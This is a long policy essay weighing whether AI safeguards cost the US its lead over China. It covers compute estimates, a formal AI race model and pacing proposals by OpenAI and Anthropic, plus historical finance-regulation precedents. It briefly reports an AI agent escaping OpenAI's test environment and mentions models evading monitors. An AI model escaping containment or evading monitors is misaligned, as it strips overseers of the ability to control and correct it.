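China's disadvantage in computing power is large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the equipment could remove, and thus how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips probably filled the buildings.

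They estimate that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about 76 percent of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, the true ratio is probably between 8 and 31.

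The site is limited by its chips, not by electricity, which China has in abundance. One of Nvidia's newer B200s does the work of more than three 910Cs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

Comparing two sites can exaggerate the difference between two countries. Wang puts the national ratio at roughly seven to one. But in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and doubt it will catch up by 2030, largely because of export controls. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

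American companies also have more money to spend on AI. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. American labs earn much more revenue too, which pays for chips and for the researchers who want to use them.

Given these advantages, the lead is surprisingly short. In the years up to 2024, the computing power used for the largest training runs grew roughly four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a sevenfold advantage would equal a lead of 14 to 17 months, about twice what Wang reports. The calculation is crude, because a country's total computing power is not the same as what it uses to train one model, but it suggests that efficient Chinese engineering and the spread of American methods offset much of the advantage in chips.

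DeepSeek had narrowed the gap before SB 53 took effect, and the law changes little now. One day is about 0.4 percent of an eight-month lead, and a 30-day wait is about an eighth. A half-year pause could use up most of the lead if China did not pause too. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accepts that America can slow down and keep its lead, but insists on a serious effort to secure reciprocal restraint from China.

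### Whether China is in the same race

All these calculations assume that China is pursuing the same goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper from May 2025, and again later that year with Loke in The Wire China. They argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, and that its leaders have not made it a national target. Beijing mainly wants companies to adopt AI so that the economy can move beyond cheap exports. They found no sign of a giant state project to build AGI. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which invoke the threat of a Chinese victory to lobby against oversight.

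*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win." If China is not trying to win, an American delay would do less harm than the competitiveness argument implies.

The strongest reply is that China's modest aims may reflect a shortage of chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to both the industry's constraints and Beijing's policy. A country without enough chips for the largest models has good reason to emphasize adoption, and could change course once it had them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence about official plans is consistent with either a lack of interest or a lack of means. Whatever the state's plans are, some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have openly named AGI as their goal.

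China's aims might also matter less than what Washington and Beijing fear about each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the mere possibility of superintelligence could set off an arms race, since neither government can safely assume that the other will hold back. By September 2026, both countries were building ever more powerful models while expressing concern about them, according to the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

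Chinese developers also compete with American ones for customers, and would do so even if China never tried to build AGI. The House committees cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with lasting dependence on Chinese technology. That is a plan to win market share. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also expected Beijing to keep supporting open models for the influence and goodwill these bring. Chinese models compete largely on price. A safeguard would help them only if it made American models noticeably more expensive or worse, and SB 53 costs too little to do that.

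## Whether losing the lead is worse than losing the safeguard

A law that adds about a day of work for developers is unlikely to end a country's lead. A long pause could, and then it matters how bad coming second would be. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI development to slow down, but *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his view that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world."

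Amodei gives two reasons to fear losing the lead. Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, which American companies are trying to prevent. If they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic adds, in its paper on 2028, that the countries in front can shape the rules and norms for AI. If all this is right, a safeguard can defeat its own purpose by delaying a careful country until a careless one overtakes it, leaving everyone to live with the careless country's AI.

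Whether this justifies dropping a safeguard depends on probabilities as well as harms. Suppose the safeguard lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *p* and raises the chance of losing the lead by *q*. If the catastrophe would do harm *H* and losing the lead would do harm *L*, the safeguard is worth having when *pH* > *qL*. Assume, in favor of the safeguard's opponents, that the two harms are equal and that each month of delay adds 3 percentage points to the chance of losing the lead. A rule that causes a one-day delay adds 0.1 points, so it is worth having if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 points. A six-month pause adds 18 points, so it is much harder to justify.

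Bauschard thinks Amodei hasn't shown that *L* is large. A better model doesn't supply the minerals, factories and trained military units that drones also need. A lead would matter if it involved a specific gap in ability, for example if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair. A leaderboard ranking alone doesn't establish such a gap. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could be dangerous, because Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. Any estimate of *L* should account for that risk.

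### Abiri's reply

Abiri accepts that AI threatens national security but argues that deregulation makes the threat worse. His evidence is strongest against the first of his three targets, the assumption that a lead lasts. He cites falling costs as well as the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. Matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 two years later. The price of running models fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2022 and October 2024. These figures show that old abilities quickly become cheap, but they are weaker evidence about the most advanced models.

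Abiri also rejects the assumption that safeguards slow developers much, and writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the electric-car makers. Tesla did earn a lot by selling emissions credits to other carmakers. But both companies also benefited from subsidies, which a testing requirement for AI doesn't provide.

Abiri's third objection is to the premise that losing the lead is worse than losing the safeguard. In the near term, he expects deregulation to leave countries exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation. Somewhat later, models could help small groups design and spread biological weapons. In the long run, countries racing toward AGI might deploy systems they can't control. Abiri concludes that deregulation accepts permanent risks in exchange for temporary benefits.

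Some harms can't be undone, such as the public release of a dangerous model's weights, but a legislature can restore a reporting duty it repealed too soon. Abiri goes too far in writing that only regulation can meaningfully suppress the near-term threats. Anthropic chose to give Mythos Preview to defenders first, though no law required it.

The speed at which AI spreads also weakens Abiri's own case for safeguards. If a Chinese developer can match an American model within eight months and publish the weights, an American rule requiring models to refuse to help with pathogens may delay access to that help by only about eight months. Some of the safeguards Abiri wants avoid this problem. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous customer no matter which country's model designed the sequence. A safeguard against losing control of the most advanced American systems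 also remains useful for as long as those systems are the most advanced.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the fear of a careless winner. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

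A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by *ε*, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With two teams, *µ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses *s*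 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | When skill matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | 0, if *µ* ≥ *en* |
| Its own capability | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*), if *µ* ≥ *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | Add (*µ* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*), if *µ* ≥ *e* |

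Putting numbers into these formulas gives:

| Case | Nobody's known | Own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Greater enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and adding teams usually doesn't either. More teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' can raise or lower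 the risk.

### What the model implies for a safeguard

In its most convincing form, the competitiveness argument involves two teams with full enmity whose capabilities everyone knows. America has 0.8 and China 0.5, a lead of 0.3. China is willing to drop all precautions, so America can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without losing, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If an American law requires a level of 0.6, America's score (its capability minus its safety level) falls to 0.2, and China can beat it with any safety level below 0.3. China then wins, and the chance of disaster is still at least 70 percent.

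But if both countries have to meet the 0.6 level, China's score is at most −0.1. America can then raise its own safety to almost 0.9 and still win, which would lower the chance of disaster to just over 10 percent.

In the case without a law, America's limit matches Amodei's advice, which Bauschard reports, that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. But this limit assumes full enmity. A rival that fears disaster more than defeat gives the leader more room to be careful. If *e* is 0.5, for example, America can choose a safety level of 0.6, twice its lead. To win, China would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less to it than letting America win, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

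These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first powerful AI permanently decides the outcome. If AI instead improves through a long series of models, a developer that loses the lead can compete again on the next model, and both sides can learn from small accidents. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each added unit of safety slows a team by the same amount and that teams never copy one another. A Chinese developer that learns partly from American models would slow down when American developers did, so the American law in the example might not change who wins.

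In later models by the political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors, the trade-off between safety and performance can change. A team that discovers a better safety method may use part of the gain to go faster, as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. The discovery then reduces risk less than expected, and can even increase it. Governments that hope to avoid regulation by paying for safety research should therefore check what developers do with the results.

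### Safeguards that protect the lead

A rule that costs time can still leave a country further ahead. Imagine a country with an eight-month lead and a 20 percent chance that spies will steal its best model's weights this year, which would wipe out the lead. Its expected lead is 0.8 × 8, or 6.4 months. Parliament is considering two laws, each of which would delay developers by a month:

- A law requiring a month of testing before release leaves the risk of theft unchanged. The expected lead falls to 0.8 × 7, or 5.6 months.
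- A law requiring better security cuts the risk of theft to 5 percent. The expected lead rises to 0.95 × 7, or about 6.7 months.

Perfect security would be worth the same sacrifice if the chance of theft were above one in eight. Supporters of the security law can therefore defend it on competitiveness grounds. The testing law may still be better if it prevents a catastrophe, but its supporters have to base their case on how much harm it could prevent.

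Past leaks make theft a reasonable worry, though they don't show how likely it is. Abiri cites the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023 and a breach at OpenAI the same year that exposed details of its AI development. People who oppose a bill like Obernolte and Trahan's June draft because they want to preserve America's lead should at least want to keep its requirement that large developers explain how they protect their model weights.

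Accidents also cause delays. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If better testing had prevented the escape, it might have saved OpenAI more time than the testing took.

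### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed something like the shared requirement that makes the race safer. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki wanted developers to promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but insisted that companies must keep building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

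OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (lower is better). Pachocki published OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing them shows competitors where the company stands, a drawback he thought the urgency outweighed. The race model gives only limited reason to worry about this disclosure. Developers already know a good deal about their own abilities, and in the two-team example with *e* = 0.5, revealing everyone's capabilities lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent.

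Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results.

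Kaplan illustrated the problem with OpenAI's own models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

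Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat by training a model so that its perplexity looked worse without making it less capable. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misbehavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' overall ability, their skill at evading monitors and how much they speed up AI research.

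Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share the worry about cheating but think a limit would do some good, and they would include it in a larger set of measures. Kaplan's objections support doing the same, since they concern the choice of metric, not the idea of a limit.

Enforcement is a bigger gap in OpenAI's proposal. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke its promise. A limit on American companies alone would also leave the problem of China unsolved. Altman had asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. The hotline can help each side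 learn of the other's accidents, but it doesn't oblige either to slow down.

### Whether the companies have changed their minds

OpenAI can point to a long record of supporting oversight of very powerful AI. In the company's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman expected periods when companies would have to solve serious safety problems with governments before going further. OpenAI attacked state laws in its March 2025 comment to the White House and asked for a voluntary federal partnership, but a company can consistently oppose fifty sets of state rules and support one international limit.

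The reasons OpenAI gave in 2025 are harder to reconcile with its new position. It warned then that burdensome state requirements could undermine the economy and national security. It would now accept stopping at a capability limit until safeguards are ready, which could delay a model far longer than California's reporting duties do. If the United States can accept that delay, it can also accept the reporting duties. OpenAI could answer that a shared limit would slow its rivals too, but it would slow Chinese developers only if they were also bound by it.

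Amodei has changed his mind more openly. According to Abiri, he told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that a slowdown made little sense then because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice America's lead. He still opposes a complete stop and wants to keep export controls on chips.

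Anthropic's requests have also grown. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws and chip controls, which had seemed to be all that was possible, were not enough. By November, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wanted federal law to require risk assessments, audits and speed limits, and to leave states mostly free to go further. Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that America has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

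Both companies also have commercial reasons to favor a coordinated slowdown. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed one, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. A common limit could preserve the leader's position or let others catch up, depending on where it was set, which is a good reason not to let the companies set it alone.

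Brockman's political spending is the strongest reason to question OpenAI's consistency. He co-signed the November proposal but is also a major donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned against a co-author of New York's frontier safety law. He may simply prefer national rules to state ones. The proposal would be more convincing if he also backed a specific federal bill with an inspector and penalties.

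## Finance: derivatives, stock listings and bank capital

Nobody can yet check most warnings about AI rules, because they concern the future. Banks and stock exchanges have used the competitiveness argument for decades, though, so some of their predictions can be compared with what happened. Four questions help in judging any such case:

1. What did the people making the argument predict?
2. Did they win?
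3. What followed?
4. What else could explain it?

The answer to the second question limits what anyone can learn about the third. If a government adopts a rule despite a warning that companies will move abroad, observers can see whether they do. If it drops the rule, nobody finds out whether they would have moved, and observers can see only whatever harm the rule might have prevented.

There are few such cases, and people know about them mostly because something dramatic followed. Governments don't hold official inquiries when lawmakers abandon a rule and no disaster follows, and they rarely hold one when an industry shrinks slowly under a bad rule. The competitiveness argument's two clearest victories in finance both preceded the 2008 crisis, so they are not fully independent evidence.

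### The exemption for swaps

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share index or an interest rate (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, 2025). Some derivatives trade on exchanges, while banks and their clients arrange others privately, or "over the counter". Many over-the-counter derivatives are swaps, in which two parties exchange payments, such as interest at a fixed rate for interest at a floating rate.

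In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), led by Brooksley Born, asked for comments on whether it should regulate over-the-counter derivatives. Other regulators and the financial industry objected that supervision could drive an $80 trillion business to "unregulated overseas locations", according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*. The $80 trillion was the total sum used to calculate payments, which is a poor measure of value or risk. Congress restricted the agency's power to make rules on swaps until March 1999, and Born left that year.

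In November 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets unanimously recommended exempting most swaps between sophisticated parties. The group, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, warned in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) that legal uncertainty could "damage U.S. leadership in these arenas by driving transactions off-shore." Congress largely followed this advice in the *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000), whose last listed purpose was "to enhance the competitive position of United States financial institutions and financial markets."

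The regulators also had a better argument, which did not depend on foreign rivals. Futures generally had to trade on an approved exchange, so if a court decided that a swap was a future, the contract might be unenforceable. The CFTC had exempted most swaps in 1993, but it had no power to exempt futures on individual companies' securities, which particularly worried dealers in credit swaps. Congress could have removed this legal doubt and still let a regulator set safety requirements for the companies that sold swaps.

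The most important swaps in 2008 were credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller promises to cover the loss if a borrower or a security defaults. They work much like insurance, but insurers have to keep reserves to pay claims. The insurance company AIG sold these swaps on mortgage securities without having to keep reserves for them. When house prices fell, it could not meet its obligations, and the government rescued it. The 2000 law had also barred state insurance regulators from intervening, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

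Six of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, called the law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis." *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout, 2011) calls the law the main cause of the crisis.

The commission's four Republicans dissented. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, three of them, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, rejected the idea that too little regulation caused the crisis. They pointed out that Spain, Britain and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and that banks failed in European countries with stricter rules than America's. They thought an explanation based largely on American law could not account for this, and blamed bad mortgages, reckless risk management and a worldwide glut of cheap credit, among other things. The fourth, Peter Wallison,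 complained in *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011) that the majority had produced a narrative instead of a coherent account of causes.

The international comparison is a strong objection to Stout's claim about the crisis as a whole, but a much weaker defense of how the law treated AIG. Even the three dissenters attributed AIG's failure partly to ineffective regulation. However, the 2000 law changed less than its critics sometimes suggest. Most swaps were already exempt, so its main effect was to take away regulators' power to reverse those exemptions. Regulators might not have used that power anyway, since the majority found that they had ample authority in many areas and chose not to use it.

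AIG's swaps unit operated in London, which helps both sides of the argument. Those who feared that business would go abroad can say that a stricter American rule might not have covered the unit at all. Their opponents can reply that the losses still fell on American taxpayers, so the country gained little from caring where the trades took place.

In 2010 Congress tested the warning that business would go overseas. The Dodd-Frank Act required many swaps to go through clearinghouses, which stand between the two parties and cover a default. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, these swaps also had to trade on exchanges or similar platforms, and dealers had to report every trade. The economists Benos, Payne and Vasios later studied the move to trading platforms and found that the most affected swaps became 12 to 19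 percent cheaper or easier to trade on their measures, mainly because dealers had to compete harder. They also found that trading between dealers in euro swaps moved from the United States to Europe. The warning was partly right about where dealers would trade, but the dealers were apparently protecting their profit margins, and their American customers got a better market. The shift overseas might have been larger if the G20 countries had not agreed in 2009 to impose similar rules.

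### Light touch in London

British ministers made the same argument. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised Britain's banks, and the law required it to consider the country's international competitiveness. In 2005 Gordon Brown, who ran the Treasury, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Ed Balls, one of Brown's ministers, said the following year that nothing should put the light-touch system at risk.

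The Financial Services Authority (FSA) went along with political pressure for light supervision. Its report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) describes how Prime Minister Tony Blair complained in 2005 that heavy-handed supervision was holding back innovation. The FSA's chairman wrote back that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. About as many supervised the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). Between January 2006 and July 2007, the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics, only one of which concerned banks' financial soundness.

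RBS collapsed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion to save it. By the end of 2011 its stake was worth about £20 billion. The FSA estimated that at the end of 2007 the bank's best-quality capital was about 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets, under the definition regulators adopted after the crisis. The new standard is at least 9.5 percent in normal times, so RBS had roughly a fifth of the capital it would need today.

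The FSA concluded that if its leaders had proposed tougher rules before the summer of 2007, they would almost certainly have faced complaints about harming London's competitiveness. *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation* reports that Adair Turner, who became chairman just before the collapse, told a parliamentary committee that there had been political pressure and that light-touch regulation was a mistake. In *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury*, the Conservative minister Hoban used the FSA's findings to attack Labour politicians, including Balls. The FSA and Hoban both had reason to blame those politicians, the FSA because it was explaining its own failure and Hoban because he belonged to a rival party. But Brown and Balls had made their remarks in public years before there was a failure to explain.

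It is harder to show that this pressure caused the failure. *The Turner Review* (2009) calls "light touch" something of a caricature and says the FSA never used the term. It puts more weight on the belief, shared by regulators around the world, that markets correct themselves. The capital rules that let RBS borrow so heavily were also international. American regulators assigned far more staff to each large bank than the FSA did, yet Citigroup still needed rescuing. The competitiveness argument probably did harm mainly by discouraging people at the FSA from questioning what nearly everybody already believed.

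### Sarbanes-Oxley and the decline of New York

The argument was less successful against the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act requires managers of listed companies to assess the internal checks that keep their accounts accurate, and outside auditors to test those checks. The SEC expected the managers' part to cost about $91,000 a year per company. In a 2005 survey, finance executives reported that their companies' first-year costs, including auditors, averaged about $4.4 million. Many of these companies were large, but the official estimate was clearly too low, and the argument's premise about cost was right to that extent.

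In November 2006 a private group of executives and scholars, known as the Paulson Committee after the Treasury secretary who had welcomed its work, warned that the United States was losing its lead in finance. It reported that the American share of money raised in global initial public offerings, those that reach beyond a company's home market, had fallen from 50 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2005. It blamed lawsuits and heavy regulation, including Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but acknowledged that foreign markets had also improved.

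Two months later the consulting firm McKinsey published a report for New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer. McKinsey predicted that without reform the United States could lose 4 to 7 percent of the world market in five years, and that as many as 60,000 securities jobs were at risk. It held up London's regulator, the FSA, as a model. Later that year RBS, a bank the FSA supervised, led the takeover of a Dutch bank, and the deal helped to ruin RBS.

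The economists Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz tested the explanation in *Has New York Become Less Competitive than London in Global Markets?* (2009). They studied companies that listed shares abroad between 1990 and 2005. These listings had fallen in New York, but also on London's main market, where Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply. London's growth was in its junior market, which attracted companies that were mostly too small for New York. Once the economists accounted for the size and other characteristics of the companies that might have listed, they found no shortfall in New York after the Act.

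They also tested whether investors had become less willing to pay extra for companies with an American listing, as would be expected if the Act had made such a listing a burden. In every year of the study, companies listed in New York were worth more than similar companies listed only at home, and this premium did not fall significantly after 2002. Companies on London's main market had no such premium.

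Luigi Zingales, an economist who served on the Paulson Committee, was more worried. In *Is the U.S. Capital Market Losing Its Competitive Edge?* (2007), he argued that the decline in global debuts was real and that changes in companies' industries and home countries did not explain it. He attributed the decline partly to better foreign markets and partly to the cost of complying with American law. Both studies can be partly right, because a company raising money for the first time may respond differently from one already listed at home that adds a second exchange.

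New York's later record supports the optimists. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, raised $25 billion there in 2014, then the largest initial public offering in history. The British chip designer Arm chose to list in New York over London in 2023, even though British ministers had courted it. New York City had about 200,000 securities jobs in 2024, more than when McKinsey issued its warning.

But regulators and Congress had made some concessions to the argument in the meantime. Regulators told auditors in 2007 to concentrate on the biggest risks. Congress exempted small listed companies from the auditor's test in 2010, and in 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. New York therefore recovered under a lighter version of the law, and the 2008 crisis and Brexit both hurt London. Still, New York has stayed ahead while large companies have remained subject to Section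 404, which contradicts the claim that it could not.

The number of companies listed in the United States peaked in 1996, six years before Sarbanes-Oxley, and has since dropped by about half. People sometimes also blame the Act for this decline.

### Business Roundtable v. SEC

Business groups have had more success in court with economic arguments against financial rules than AI companies have had against state laws. The best-known example is a rule on elections to company boards. Normally a company's directors choose the candidates listed on the ballot it sends to shareholders, and anyone who wants to run a rival candidate has to pay for a separate campaign. In 2010 the SEC voted three to two to let shareholders put their own candidates on the company's ballot if they had held at least 3 percent of its voting shares for three years.

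The Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce sued. The SEC has to consider how its rules affect "efficiency, competition, and capital formation", a duty that Mongone, in *Business Roundtable*, traces to a 1996 law. In July 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down because the agency had not done this properly. Writing for three judges, Ginsburg (2011), in *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, found several faults:

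- The SEC guessed that directors might not spend much to oppose shareholders' candidates. It offered no evidence and no estimate, although the Chamber had supplied figures of $4 million to $14 million for recent contests at larger companies.
- It relied on two unpersuasive studies to show that the rule would improve companies' performance, and dismissed others that found the opposite.
- It discounted some of the rule's costs, but not its benefits, on the ground that state law already gave shareholders the right to elect directors.
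- It did not deal adequately with the concern that union and government pension funds would use the rule to win concessions unrelated to the value of the shares.

The business groups only had to show that the SEC had not done enough work to know whether the rule would hurt companies, not that it would. By contrast, when xAI challenged California's training-data law, it had to show that it would probably win on its constitutional claims, and the judge ruled against it for relying on generalizations. Thin evidence about costs therefore hurts the agency in the first kind of case and the company in the second.

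The statute does not mention foreign rivals, and "competition" in it ordinarily means competition between companies. But a threat that investment or share listings will move abroad fits easily under "capital formation". The title of one study that opponents sent to the SEC used "competitiveness" in place of "competition".

The safeguards at issue in most AI cases are state laws, and no federal statute requires a state legislature to analyze the economic effects of its laws. But if Congress passed a bill like the FRONTIER Act, told an agency to write detailed rules on audits, and required it to consider American competitiveness, a developer could challenge each rule by attacking the agency's forecasts about China. Those forecasts would be far harder to defend than an estimate of what a board election costs.

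How hard this would be depends on the judges. The appeals court in Washington was more forgiving in 2014, when it accepted that the SEC could not quantify the benefits of making companies disclose their use of minerals from war zones. In 2023 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi struck down an SEC rule on share buybacks, partly because the agency had not properly assessed the rule's costs and benefits.

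The predicted expensive election fights did not happen. After the SEC lost, large investors persuaded companies one by one to adopt much the same arrangement voluntarily. Most of the biggest American companies now have it, and shareholders have almost never used it. This is an imperfect test of the prediction, because companies usually limited how many candidates could run and who could join together to nominate them. A mandatory rule might have produced more contests, but probably not a large number.

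### Bank capital and Britain's new objective

The most recent fight is over bank capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. In July 2023, months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed adopting the last part of Basel III, an international agreement. They expected the change to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent overall. At that rate, a bank that had needed $100 billion would need about $116 billion.

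Banks replied with television advertisements and testimony that the rule would make loans more expensive and put them at a disadvantage against foreign banks and lightly regulated lenders. The claim about foreign banks was easier to check than most claims about China, because other countries were adopting the same agreement. The Bank of England expected its version to raise British banks' capital requirements by less than 1 percent. This only partly supports the American banks, because British banks could still have to hold more capital than American ones if their requirements were higher to begin with.

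In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a weaker version that would have raised the biggest banks' capital requirements by 9 percent, but American regulators never adopted it. In 2026, under new leadership, they proposed a replacement. They expected it, together with a change to the surcharge on the largest banks, to reduce requirements slightly.

In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its own version by a year, to January 2027, because it did not know what the United States would do and was concerned about competitiveness. The European Union has also delayed its rules on banks' trading risks more than once, to keep its banks on equal terms with American ones. Each delay gave banks in other countries a stronger argument for delay there too. A government that treats the asymmetry premise as a fixed fact about its rivals can therefore overlook how much those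 rivals are reacting to its own decisions.

The Bank of England had a legal reason to consider competitiveness. When Parliament abolished the FSA after the financial crisis, it dropped the agency's duty to have regard to competitiveness. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 restored the duty in a stronger form, giving both of the FSA's successors an objective to facilitate the international competitiveness of the British economy, particularly its financial sector, and its growth in the medium to long term.

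The new objective has limits that the old duty lacked. It is secondary, so the regulators may pursue it only in ways compatible with their main objectives, such as keeping banks sound and protecting consumers. The Act also ties it to international standards, which should discourage Britain from setting weaker rules than other countries. And because the objective refers to growth in the "long term", a regulator can answer a bank that wants a rule dropped this year by pointing out that a banking crisis would badly damage growth.

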